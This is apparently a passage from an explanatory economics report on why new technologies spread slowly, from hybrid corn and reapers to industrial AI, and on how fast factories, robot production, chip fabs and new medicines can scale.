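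Both equations fit many sales records well, but David (2003) shows in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* that a good fit is weak evidence that a lack of information delayed adoption. Suppose every firm knows about a cheaper method, but only some use it. Those firms earn more on each unit of capacity, reinvest the profit and outgrow the rest. The new method's share of output then also follows a logistic curve, even though every firm knew about the method from the start.

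The steepness of an adoption curve can also mislead. A single hybrid corn curve for the whole United States would be much flatter than Iowa's, mainly because suitable seed reached the South years later. Someone who had only the national figures and applied the infection theory would wrongly conclude that hybrids were less profitable than the Iowa figures suggest.

David also objects to the assumption that an innovation is better for everyone from the start. To get the most out of hybrid corn, a farmer needed more fertiliser, more water and better weed control, as well as enough cash to buy new seed after a failed harvest. A farmer who knew this and couldn't easily borrow might sensibly have kept the old seed.

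### Thresholds of size and wages

David had developed this idea in a 1966 study of the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for harvesting grain. Reapers suitable for commercial production date from the 1830s, but Midwestern farmers bought few until the 1850s. A reaper cost about as much to own whether it cut 10 acres a year or 100, while the labour it saved grew with the acreage. It was therefore worth buying only on farms with more grain than

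threshold acreage = yearly cost of owning the reaper / (daily wage × days of labour saved per acre)

If a reaper costs $25 a year and saves half a day's labour per acre, a farm needs 50 acres of grain to recover the cost when the wage is $1 a day, but only 40 when it is $1.25. David estimated that the actual break-even acreage was 21 acres above the average farm's grain acreage in 1849–53, and only 5 acres above it in the next four years. Farms were growing, and according to the Richmond Fed, railway building had raised Midwestern wages relative to the price of reapers.

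This model also produces an S-shaped curve, without any spread of information. Most farms are medium-sized, so as the size threshold falls, a few large farms adopt first, then many medium-sized ones, and finally the few very small ones.

David compared the threshold only with the average farm. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, used the whole range of farm sizes in Ontario to predict how many reapers farmers would own, and his predictions followed the actual numbers. Improvements in the reaper's design mattered most, including a self-raking model that needed one operator instead of two. Larger grain acreages came second and changes in wages and prices third, whereas David had put wages and prices first. Pomfret also found that the same rise in wages could have little effect while the threshold was above the size of most farms, but a large effect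 once the threshold fell to the middle of the range, where many farms were clustered.

The threshold model assumes that each farmer who uses a reaper must own one. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, found that surprisingly many early buyers in the northern United States had small farms, and that local markets and cooperative exchanges let farmers share reapers. Pomfret had looked for such arrangements in Canada and found none that undermined the model. Sharing may have been rarer there, but the newer evidence is a serious problem for applying a threshold based on the size of a single farm to the United States.

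Wages can delay adoption even where sharing equipment is easy. Tractors seemed to spread too slowly on American farms, because most farmers bought them in the 1940s and 1950s even though they had cost about the same, after inflation, in the 1920s. The historian Sally Clarke estimated that for every corn-belt farmer who had a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one. Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* models American farms between 1910 and 1960 on the assumption that farmers were fully informed and could rent any amount of tractor time, so neither ignorance nor farm size can cause a delay in the model.

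But the tractors of 1920 were much worse than later ones. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate that average quality more than doubled by 1955. Farm wages also stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934 and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses needed more labour than tractors, so low wages made horses worth keeping. Given the actual paths of wages, prices and quality, their model reproduces the slow start and the later surge. It predicts about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s if wages had stayed at their 1910 level, and an even larger shortfall if quality had not improved.

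Manuelli and Seshadri's tractor model is good evidence that slow adoption need not be a mistake, but it does not show that farmers faced no other obstacles. They chose the model's parameters to match the number of tractors in 1910 and 1960, so only the years in between can test it. They also averaged wages and prices over five years, partly to make up for leaving out adjustment costs. And because they take quality improvements as given, they do not explain why manufacturers needed decades to make a tractor that most farmers wanted.

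### Keeping the old machine

A firm that already owns a working machine compares different costs from a firm that is starting out. The money it spent on the old machine is gone whatever it does, so it should keep the machine as long as

running cost of the old machine < full cost of the new one

where the full cost includes both running the new machine and paying for it. The Australian economist W. E. G. Salter set out this rule in 1960, and economists call models of this kind vintage-capital models, because machines of different ages work side by side.

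Suppose the old machine costs 60 per unit of output to run, and would cost 85 if the firm had to buy it again. The new one costs 70 in full. A firm building a factory today would choose the new machine, which is 15 cheaper. The owner of an old machine would keep it, because 60 is less than 70. If the full cost of the new machine falls by 3% a year, it reaches 60 when

70 × 0.97^t = 60, so t = ln(60/70) / ln(0.97) ≈ 5.1 years

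The owner therefore waits about five years, even though the new technology is already better for anyone starting from nothing.

If the new machine never becomes cheap enough to justify scrapping a working old one, owners replace old machines only as they wear out. If machines last 20 years and their ages are evenly spread, 5% are replaced each year, and the new type takes 16 years to go from 10% to 90% of machines in use.

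Differences between technologies broadly fit the explanation that firms wait for old equipment to wear out. Manuelli and Seshadri list studies that found takeover times of 54 years for steam locomotives, 25 for diesels, and more than 20 for a type of steel furnace, all longer than hybrid corn took even in the slowest state. Farmers buy seed every year, so they can switch without waiting for old equipment to wear out. But expensive, long-lived equipment differs from seed in other ways too, so durability is unlikely to be the whole reason.

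The rule also cannot explain why people sometimes keep buying the old technology. American farmers continued to invest in new horses while the total number of horses fell. V. V. Chari and Hugo Hopenhayn suggested in 1991 that new investment in an old technology can be profitable when there is already plenty of capital suited to it. Manuelli and Seshadri argue more simply that horses and tractors were close but imperfect substitutes, so many farms had a use for both.

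Rapid improvement can also be a reason to wait. A buyer who expects better machines next year also expects today's machine to lose value. If a machine costs 100 and interest is 4%, owning it for the first year costs about 7 when its price falls by 3% a year and about 24 when its price falls by 20% a year, ignoring wear. The full cost of 70 in the earlier example has to include this loss, so it would be higher if buyers expected faster progress.

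### The value of waiting

Firms may also wait because they don't know what a new machine will be worth. If they can't recover the purchase price, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), which treats an investment opportunity like a financial option, a right to buy something later with no obligation to do so.

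In their basic model the value of a project moves up and down at random. The firm should invest only when

value / cost > β / (β − 1)

If the interest rate r equals the payout rate (the yearly income from the finished project, as a share of its value), then

β = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2r/σ²)

where σ is the volatility, or the typical size of yearly percentage changes in the project's value. With both rates at 4% and volatility at 20%, β is 2 and the threshold is also 2. The firm should turn down a project worth 1.9 times its cost, at least for now. With volatility at 40%, β is about 1.37 and the project has to be worth about 3.7 times its cost. With almost no volatility the threshold is close to 1, as in an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits.

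A pending regulation can have a similar effect, and can delay investment more than a known but stricter rule would. Suppose a plant costs 100 and will be worth 160 if a new rule is lenient and 60 if it is strict, with equal chances. Building now gives an expected gain of 10. If the firm waits for the decision, it builds only under the lenient rule, so it has a half chance of gaining 60, for an expected gain of 30. Waiting is better unless the delay costs more than 20. If the government had instead announced a fairly strict rule under which the plant would be worth 105, the firm would have built at once, even though 105 is less than the average of 110 under the pending rule.

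Dixit and Pindyck's formula does not apply directly to this example because it assumes that uncertainty never ends. A regulatory decision can end the uncertainty in a single day, and all the firms that were waiting may then invest at the same time.

The theory has some direct support. Ryan Kellogg's 2014 study of oil drilling in Texas found that companies drilled fewer wells when oil prices were expected to be more volatile, and the size of the response was close to what the theory predicts. But drilling fits the theory unusually well, because a company with a lease can often wait without losing the oil to anyone else. Waiting is worth less when a competitor might take the market first. It is also of little use if a firm can learn how well a technology suits it only by installing it.

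Regulatory uncertainty does not seem to have held back the use of AI in American factories, at least until 2021. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a Census Bureau survey that asked plant managers what had prevented or delayed their use of AI. About 43% named its cost, 28% the difficulty of finding a use for it and 12% a lack of expertise. Only about 1% named uncertainty about government regulations or industry standards. The survey is weak evidence about medicines or power plants, which need official approval before use.

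### Building takes time, and hurrying costs more

Even a firm that has decided to invest cannot use its new equipment straight away. In 1982 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott built this delay into a model of the whole economy. They assumed that a capital project takes four quarters to complete, with spending spread evenly over the year, and produces nothing until it is finished. If good news makes every firm start more projects, investment spending rises over several quarters, and capacity rises later.

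Kydland and Prescott built their model to explain booms and recessions. It matched several features of American business cycles, but this is only indirect evidence about the adoption of new technologies. The model also fixes the construction time, so firms in the model cannot pay to finish sooner.

In other models, firms can pay to install machines faster. Economists usually assume that the extra costs of installation, such as overtime and disrupted production, rise with the square of its speed. Suppose these costs are 0.25 times the square of the number of machines a firm installs in a year. Installing 40 machines over four years, at 10 a year, costs an extra 25 a year, or 100 in total. Installing all 40 in one year costs an extra 400. A firm would pay the additional 300 only if having the machines sooner was worth more than that. The square is mathematically convenient, but real costs need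 not follow it, and some steps cannot go faster at any price.

Construction time can also reduce the value of waiting. A firm that waits for good news before it starts building may miss the best years while it builds. Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed in 1996 that uncertainty, which usually delays investment, can have a weaker effect when construction lags are long, or can even lead firms to invest earlier.

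### Technologies that need other inventions

The new technologies discussed so far are machines that firms can buy in finished form. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, are useful across most of the economy but need many further inventions before they pay off. In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, first circulated in 1994, Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg modelled what happens to an economy while people develop these inventions.

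In their model, producers combine a general-purpose technology with components made for it, as a factory combines electric power with motors, switches and suitable machine tools. More components make the technology more productive. In a simple version, a new technology overtakes the old one when

λ × number of new components > number of old components

where λ is how many times more productive the new technology would be with the same number of components. If λ is 2, producers switch once the new technology has half as many components as the old one. Until then some skilled workers develop components that nobody yet uses, and total output stagnates or falls. Growth speeds up after the switch.

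Each developer's decision also depends on what the others do. A company that makes components for the new technology earns nothing from them until enough components are available to persuade producers to switch. If it expects other developers to hold back, it has reason to hold back too.

The model explains why a superior invention might have little effect for years, but its account of the slump is less convincing. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt pointed out that research employs too small a share of the workforce for output to fall much when workers move into it. They also noted that the model's slump begins as soon as the technology arrives, whereas historical slowdowns came much later, if at all. Factory electrification had a mixed record outside the United States, which is another reason to doubt that every general-purpose technology follows the same sequence.

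### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson gave another reason why productivity might fall before it rises. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology also have to retrain staff, redesign their work and collect data. These efforts create lasting value, but national statistics mostly do not count them as investment.

Suppose a firm uses inputs worth 100 to make goods worth 100. It then moves 5% of its staff to redesigning production and makes goods worth only 95. Measured productivity falls by 5%, although the firm has also made a new production system worth 5. Some years later, the new system lets the same inputs produce goods worth 108. Measured productivity is now 8% above its starting level, which overstates the improvement because the statistics don't count the new system as an input. A graph of measured productivity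 dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that, after correcting for such investments related to computer hardware and software, US total factor productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. They inferred the size of the investments mainly from firms' stock-market value, so the estimate depends on investors having valued those firms correctly.

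Evidence from American factories suggests that many of the losses are real rather than measurement errors, which gives even a well-informed firm a reason to wait. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 22.8% of about 28,500 surveyed plants used AI in 2021, before the spread of chatbots. Typical uses of industrial AI include checking products with cameras, predicting equipment failures and forecasting sales.

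McElheran and colleagues (2025) measured plants' AI use with an index based on survey answers. Among otherwise similar plants, those one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.33% lower total factor productivity. When the researchers followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms between 2012 and 2017, they found a fall of about 2% for a similar difference in AI use.

A third method gave a far larger loss, of about 44%. It relies on the fact that plants used AI more when their managers did not report a lack of AI expertise. If this expertise affects productivity only through the use of AI, the method can separate the effect of AI from the other advantages of well-run plants. The estimate applies to marginal adopters, about 3% of the sample, which used AI only because they had the expertise. Many of them had digitised little of their information, so their AI systems probably had poor data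 to learn from.

The direction of the effect is more credible than the 44% figure. Better-managed plants are more likely to use AI, which should make AI look more beneficial than it is, yet all three methods found losses. But managers who do not report a lack of AI expertise may differ in ways the survey did not measure. The plant-level estimate also leaves out effects elsewhere in a firm. By the same kind of estimate, plants that did not use AI had about 40% higher labour productivity if other plants in the same firm used it.

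McElheran and colleagues also found signs of costly reorganisation inside the plants. AI use increased stocks of half-finished goods, which suggests that production ran less smoothly. Plants bought more robots and cut staff in the short run. The losses were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old, and up to about half of the loss at these plants may have come from dropping management practices that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with frontline workers. Older plants had more to lose because they had spent years perfecting the methods that AI disrupted. This resembles the vintage-capital model, but with working habits instead of machines.

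Firms that used AI by 2017 had faster growth in sales, employment and labour productivity over the next four years, and the gains were largest at younger firms. But these figures include only firms that survived until 2021, so they leave out any that failed because of the initial losses. The researchers also did not know exactly when each firm adopted AI or how long the losses lasted.

A temporary loss can make delay reasonable even if adoption pays off in the end. A firm that loses 10 a year for two years and then gains 5 a year does not break even until the end of year six, ignoring interest. A firm that cannot borrow enough to cover the first two years has to wait, however large the later gains would be.

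### After a sudden improvement

These models predict different responses when a technology suddenly becomes much better or cheaper. The examples in the table use numbers from earlier in the section where possible.

| Model | Sudden improvement | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from users | Higher profits double n from 0.3 to 0.6 when 5% of firms have adopted | Time to reach 90% falls from 17 years to just under 9 |
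| Threshold | The yearly cost of a reaper halves | Threshold falls from 50 acres to 25, and farms between these sizes adopt at once |
| Vintage capital | Full cost of the new machine falls from 70 to 50 | Owners replace working machines at once |
| Value of waiting | Value of the project rises from 1.5 to 3 times its cost | Firms invest at 20% volatility but still wait at 40% |
| Time to build | Firms double their orders | No extra capacity for a year, and higher costs for firms that hurry |
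| General-purpose technology | λ rises from 2 to 5 | The technology needs a fifth as many components as the old one, instead of half, before producers switch |
| J-curve | Many firms adopt together | Productivity falls further at first, then rises |

The size of the improvement matters most in the threshold and vintage-capital models. If the new machine's full cost falls from 70 to 65 instead of 50, no owner replaces an old machine immediately, and the five-year wait shrinks only to about two and a half years. A slightly larger cut, to just below 60, would make all of them replace their machines immediately. Real firms have different running costs, so their response would be more gradual, but it could still be abrupt if many had similar equipment.

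A sudden improvement can also make firms wait longer to buy if they take it as a sign of more to come. They would then expect any machine they bought now to lose value quickly, and they might be less sure which version to buy. This is most likely for costly equipment that is hard to resell, and matters much less for something a firm can rent by the month.

New firms should adopt faster than old ones when existing equipment or habits cause the delay. They have no machines to scrap and fewer routines to disrupt, as the results for young manufacturers suggest. An economy where new firms can easily enter and expand might therefore adopt a technology quickly even if most existing firms hold back. New firms have no such advantage if the obstacle is a lack of information.

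Demand can also exceed supply. In the vintage-capital example, a cut in full cost from 70 to 50 would lead every owner to order a new machine on the same day. If manufacturers could replace only a tenth of the old machines each year, the last owner would get a new one after ten years, twice as long as the wait before the improvement.

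## How quickly can factories be built or retooled?

A firm's wait for new machines depends partly on how quickly other firms can build or convert the factories that make them. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai began trial production eight months after groundbreaking. A plant for the most advanced computer chips usually takes three to five years to build and bring to full output.

### From design to full output

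A manufacturer starts by designing the plant, finding a site and applying for permits. Builders then put up the shell, with its power, water and ventilation. Engineers install the machines and qualify them, which means running tests until the output is consistently good enough to sell. The last step is the ramp to full capacity, during which staff find the causes of stoppages and defects.

Several of these steps can overlap. Builders can lay foundations before the design is final, and the firm can order machines and train staff during construction. But engineers cannot install a machine until both it and the building are ready, and production can ramp up only after that.

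Suppose design takes 4 months, construction 12, delivery of the machines 15, installation and qualification 4, and the ramp-up to full output 6. If the firm orders the machines as soon as the design is done, the plant reaches full output after 4 + 15 + 4 + 6 = 29 months. Faster construction would not help, because the building is finished three months before the machines arrive. If the firm waits until the building is finished to order the machines, the total is 41 months. Ordering early is risky, though, because a late design change can leave the firm with the wrong machines.

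Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, collected factory build times for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, and they think 6 to 9 is possible if demand is huge and funding is not a constraint. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. One of their main examples of a fast build is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which took eight months. That figure excludes the design work beforehand and the gradual increase in production afterwards, and Tesla's engineers could learn from a California production line that was already making the same car.

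Retooling an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Ford needed 8 to 10 months to convert its 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles. An existing plant already has a building, a power supply and a workforce, so retooling can save a Western firm more than a year. It saves much less in China, where firms build new plants almost as fast as they can retool old ones. However, the owner loses output during the conversion. Converting a car plant to make something less like a car would probably also require more new machinery than Ford needed.

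### Wartime conversions

Wars show how fast production can grow when governments will pay almost anything for it. Denain and Rivière compared how fast output grew before and after six wartime shocks. In the table, a multiplier of 2.8 means each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
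| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small attack drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

At the faster rate, American fighter output would grow 22-fold in three years, compared with twofold at the earlier rate. Much of this speed came from existing factories and workers. American carmakers stopped making civilian cars in early 1942 and turned their plants over to military production. The government decided what they should make and was certain to buy it.

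The United States had no comparable industry to convert to synthetic rubber production, and even with massive government funding it took four years to build one from near zero. Drones were at the other extreme, because people could assemble them in workshops without a purpose-built factory. Output of small drones that pilots steer through an on-board camera passed two million a year. This seems inconsistent with the 32% annual growth in the table, because at that rate it would take 19 years to go from 10,000 drones to two million. The growth figure may reflect a broader category of drones.

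In peacetime nobody can order carmakers to stop making cars, so a new industry has to outbid existing ones for buildings, workers and materials. Artillery shell production is probably the best guide to how quickly output can grow in peacetime. The United States and the European Union, which were not at war themselves, ordered more shells without reorganising the rest of their economies, and output still grew by 70% a year after hardly growing at all.

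Private demand may last longer than war orders, which could make firms more willing to build factories. Military production fell sharply once the fighting stopped, and a firm that expects such a drop has little reason to build a plant that needs ten years to pay for itself.

### How many robots could the world make?

Denain and Rivière used these cases to estimate how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. They leave out the effect of robots helping to build more robots, which they expect would shorten the timeline after the first few waves of production.

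The table gives their estimates of production in 2025 and of the yearly rate the world could reach by the end of 2030 if demand jumped at the end of 2027.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time (2022–25 trend) | Clearly achievable by end of 2030 | Higher but plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
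| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | no detailed forecast | no detailed forecast |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | no detailed forecast | no detailed forecast |

Denain and Rivière based these forecasts on factories and parts, but they first tried a simpler method drawn from the wartime cases. They assumed that humanoid production would reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, and that its growth would slow to a doubling every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. They judged that the most comparable shocks had raised yearly growth multipliers by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar shock would raise humanoid growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold a year. After three years at that rate, output would be roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year.

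The range of 1.4 to 2.2 fits the planes, tanks and shells, but not rubber, which sped up far more, or drones, which sped up less. Rubber may be the closest match for humanoid robots, since both started from almost nothing. But humanoid output was already growing fourfold a year by 2025, nearly as fast as wartime rubber, so it may have less room to speed up. That growth is also poor evidence about a mass market, because most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing.

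By the same method, the doubling time would fall to between 5 and 8 months for quadrupeds and between 10 and 16 months for the more established types. The estimate is least convincing for robotic arms, whose output has grown slowly because the market is mature. That slow growth is weak evidence of how fast manufacturers could expand if they had to.

The forecast based on factories and parts is lower for humanoids, mainly because firms would spend much of 2028 building plants. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière based this estimate on RoboFab, the American robot maker Agility's factory, which has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assumed it would reach 60% of that target, or 6,000 a year. This was far above its output at the time, which was between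 150 and 500 a year, but car plants do make about as many vehicles per square foot as the estimate assumes for robots.

Denain and Rivière estimate that building these 20 plants would take 40,000 workers and running them another 40,000 to 120,000, most of whom could train during construction. The estimate for running them may be much too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and with the same number of workers per square foot, the 20 plants would need nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière expect larger plants to use labour more efficiently, but efficiency would have to improve more than sixfold for even 120,000 workers to be enough.

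### When parts run out

A finished factory is of little use without parts. The scarcest parts for humanoids are precision reducers, sets of gears that turn the fast, weak rotation of a motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The humanoid design that Denain and Rivière used has six planetary reducers, a type suited to joints that bear weight, such as those in the thighs. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, so the most humanoids it could make is

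3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 a year

This limit of 500,000 humanoids a year is about 30 times the output of 2025, but it assumes that robot makers get every planetary reducer in the world, including those that other industries now buy. Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, give the same limit, since about 2 million are made a year and each robot needs four. Doubling the supply of only one type would therefore not allow any more humanoids to be built. Doubling both would raise the limit to a million, at which point strain wave reducers, used in wrists and fingers, would also run out.

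These limits can rise, because reducers are much easier to make than chips. They need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres, and no cleanrooms. Chinese firms are already investing heavily and accepting low profits, and many are close to the robot makers they supply, so they can improve designs quickly. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans. They think it could grow 10- to 30-fold after a jump in demand, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

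But production of other parts would also have to grow. By their estimates, the world currently makes enough torque sensors for 1.25 million humanoids a year and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. These are probably underestimates, since public data on such parts is scarce. Robots with more dexterous hands would need more parts. Tesla's current Optimus robot has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers followed, the number of reducers per robot could triple. Warehouse work and light manufacturing may not need such hands, and better software can make up for simpler ones.

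Todd (2025) is far more optimistic. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, he argues that manufacturers could reach a billion humanoids a year within five years by converting existing industry, especially car plants. He bases this estimate on how much material these industries already process. However, Denain and Rivière's figures suggest that making a humanoid takes about as much factory floor space as making a car. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so converting every car plant would yield fewer than 100 million humanoids a year. A billion humanoids of the design above would also need 2,000 times as many planetary reducers as the world now makes. Todd's number may be a fair guess at eventual demand, but five years looks too short unless robots do much of the building.

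### Why chip plants take longer

Chip plants, or fabs, are slow to build even for companies with plenty of money and experience. TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge chips. Its chairman, C. C. Wei, said in *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up. In *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said the total is five to seven years if it includes developing a new generation of chips.

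Fabs take a long time to build partly because they contain so much equipment. In a 2025 talk, Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that has helped to build almost 300 fabs, said that a large fab has about 2,000 machines, each with some 50 connections for power, gases, water and so on, or 100,000 connections in all (Semiconductor Digest). *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) reports that a single extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography system, which prints the finest patterns onto silicon, fills 40 freight containers.

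TSMC's second fab in Arizona shows how long work can continue after the building is up. Builders raised the last steel beam in February 2024 (GPEC, *TSMC Arizona achieves ‘topping’ milestone on second fab*, 2024) and finished the structure in 2025. The first machines were due to arrive only in the last quarter of 2026 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). The target for volume production is the second half of 2027, about three and a half years after the last beam (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026). Before then, engineers have to install the machines and get them to make usable chips consistently, and customers have to test their designs on the new line.

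Some of that wait was TSMC's choice. An earlier schedule published by NIST, a US government agency, had the fab starting production in 2028, and TSMC brought the date forward as demand for AI chips grew.

Fabs take longer to build in the United States than in Taiwan, though estimates of the gap vary with what they count. The table also draws on McKinsey Global Institute's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply*, which covers plants for an older, simpler type of chip.

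| Source | Period counted | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerWey | Start of construction to production, 2010–20 | 21 months | 30 months |
| Semiconductor Digest | Permits and design to first production | 20 months | 38 months |
| McKinsey Global Institute | Start of construction to first production | 12–16 months | over 24 months |

Blaschitz thinks the main reason is experience. Taiwanese builders do the same job every day, so they can work from drawings with half the detail that Western builders need. McKinsey's analysts point to longer working hours in Asia and to stricter Western regulations, which can force firms to choose designs that take longer to build. They found that permits themselves add only a few months, because much of the paperwork can be done during construction.

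VerWey's historical data fits the idea that builders get faster with practice. American fabs took an average of 665 days to build in the 1990s, when firms built 55 of them, and 918 days in the 2010s, when they built only 22. The greater complexity of newer fabs is unlikely to explain most of this slowdown, because Taiwan's average rose only from 610 to 642 days over the same period. If lack of practice is the cause, American builders should get faster as they build more fabs. Blaschitz also recommends testing a detailed digital model of the fab during the design stage, so that engineers can find problems before builders run into them.

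### Waiting for the machines that make chips

The supply of EUV machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes, may limit chip production more than the supply of buildings does. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that ASML planned to raise output of its most important machines by about 30% in each of the next two years, without building new cleanrooms. That would be a total increase of about 69%, which is fast for such a complicated product. Yet in October 2026 ASML warned that it would still not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028 (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up*, 2026). Chipmakers were already trying to place orders for 2029 and 2030 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment*).

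TSMC's managers told investors in July that they expected no bottlenecks in their own expansion, because they plan with their suppliers well in advance. Both companies could be right, since a large customer that booked early gets its machines on time, while a newcomer might wait longer for equipment than for a building.

TSMC also has quicker ways to make more chips. It is retooling machines from its 5-nanometre process for the newer 3-nanometre one and increasing output at its existing fabs. Its 13 new plants in Taiwan will add far more capacity, but building many at once does not make the first one open sooner.

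### How long machines last

For its national accounts, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis assumes that metalworking machinery lasts about 16 years on average and an industrial building about 31. If owners waited for these assets to wear out, they would replace about 6% of the machines each year, and the takeover time for a new type would be about 13 years for machines and 25 for buildings.

Accounting rules can make equipment seem shorter-lived than it is. An analyst on TSMC's April call noted that some machines that began making 3-nanometre chips in late 2022 would be fully depreciated by 2027, which implies an accounting life of about five years. But the machines keep working after that, and TSMC's finance chief said that profit margins on older processes are then generally very high, which gives owners little reason to scrap the machines.

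An owner in a hurry can replace all of its equipment at once without waiting for it to wear out, as Ford's conversion in Louisville shows. This is much harder for a whole economy. If machine makers can replace only 6% of the stock each year, replacing all of it in two years would take about eight times their normal output. They would first have to expand their own factories, and they might reasonably decide not to expand that much, because orders would collapse for a decade or more once every customer had new machines.

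## Why do new medicines take about a decade to reach patients?

A new medicine needs a factory too, but its developer usually spends much longer proving that it is safe and effective. Drugs that reach the market typically do so eight to ten years after a person first takes them. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, and estimates of the share that succeed range from about one in fifteen to one in eight.

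### From laboratory to approval

In the preclinical stage, researchers choose a target in the body, such as a protein involved in a disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. They adjust the molecule until it works well and seems to do little else, then test it on cells and animals. Before testing it on people in the United States, the company, known as the trial's sponsor, must send an investigational new drug (IND) application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The trial can start 30 days later unless the FDA objects.

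Human testing usually has three phases. Phase I checks safety and dosage in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. In phase II, a few hundred patients take the drug, which gives the first evidence of whether it works. Phase III measures benefits and harms in hundreds or thousands of patients, usually by comparing the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The sponsor then applies for approval, and FDA staff review the results and inspect the factory.

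Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, estimated averages for each stage in a study for the US health department.

| Stage | Length | Patients per trial | Drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 31 months | none | 68% |
| Phase I | 28 months | 51 | 60% |
| Phase II | 34 months | 235 | 36% |
| Phase III | 38 months | 630 | 66% |
| FDA review | 16 months | none | 88% |

Multiplying the last four success rates gives 12.5%, the chance that a drug entering phase I reaches the market. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) puts this chance at 6.7% for 2014–2023, down from 7.9% three years earlier. Part of the gap probably comes from what each source counts. Citeline, which sells data on drug development, counts each disease a drug is tested against as a separate attempt. A drug that fails against four diseases and succeeds against a fifth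 therefore has a success rate of 20%, even though it reached the market.

### Eight years or ten and a half?

Estimates of how long human testing and review take also differ. *Accelerating Drug Development*, by Smith, Hart and colleagues, found a median of about 8 years from the start of phase I to approval for drugs first approved anywhere in the world in 2020–2024, excluding Covid-19 products. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites an older figure of 10.5 years for 2011–2020 (2.3 years for phase I, 3.6 for phase II, 3.3 for phase III and 1.3 for review).

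One reason for the difference is that a few very slow drugs raise the mean but hardly affect the median. In *Timelines of translational science*, clinical development took between 4 and 20 years, with a median of 8 and a mean of 9.4.

Adding up the phases can also overstate the total, because they often overlap. In Sertkaya and Berger's data, phase I lasts 28 months on average, but phase II begins only 17 months after phase I starts. The full lengths of the three phases add up to 100 months, but counting from the start of each step to the start of the next gives about 70. If the 10.5-year figure ignores such overlaps, it could be too high by a similar amount.

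IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) gives the highest recent estimate, a median of 10 years for 2025. IQVIA runs clinical trials and sells data about them. Its estimate is probably higher than Smith and colleagues' because it also includes the time spent planning the trials and closing them down.

These figures exclude the earlier science. *Timelines of translational science* found that the median time from when research on a technology took off to the first approved drug was 36 years, and that 29 years passed before the first clinical trial.

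### Where the time goes

The time from a drug's first trial to its approval includes waiting for the disease to progress and the drug to act, finding patients and running the trials, idle gaps between phases, and official review. Published figures allow only a rough breakdown of this time. According to IQVIA's *Global trends in R&D 2025* (2025), a whole programme took 9.3 years (112 months) in 2024. Enrolling patients took 15.9 months, and gaps between trials added 17 months over the programme.

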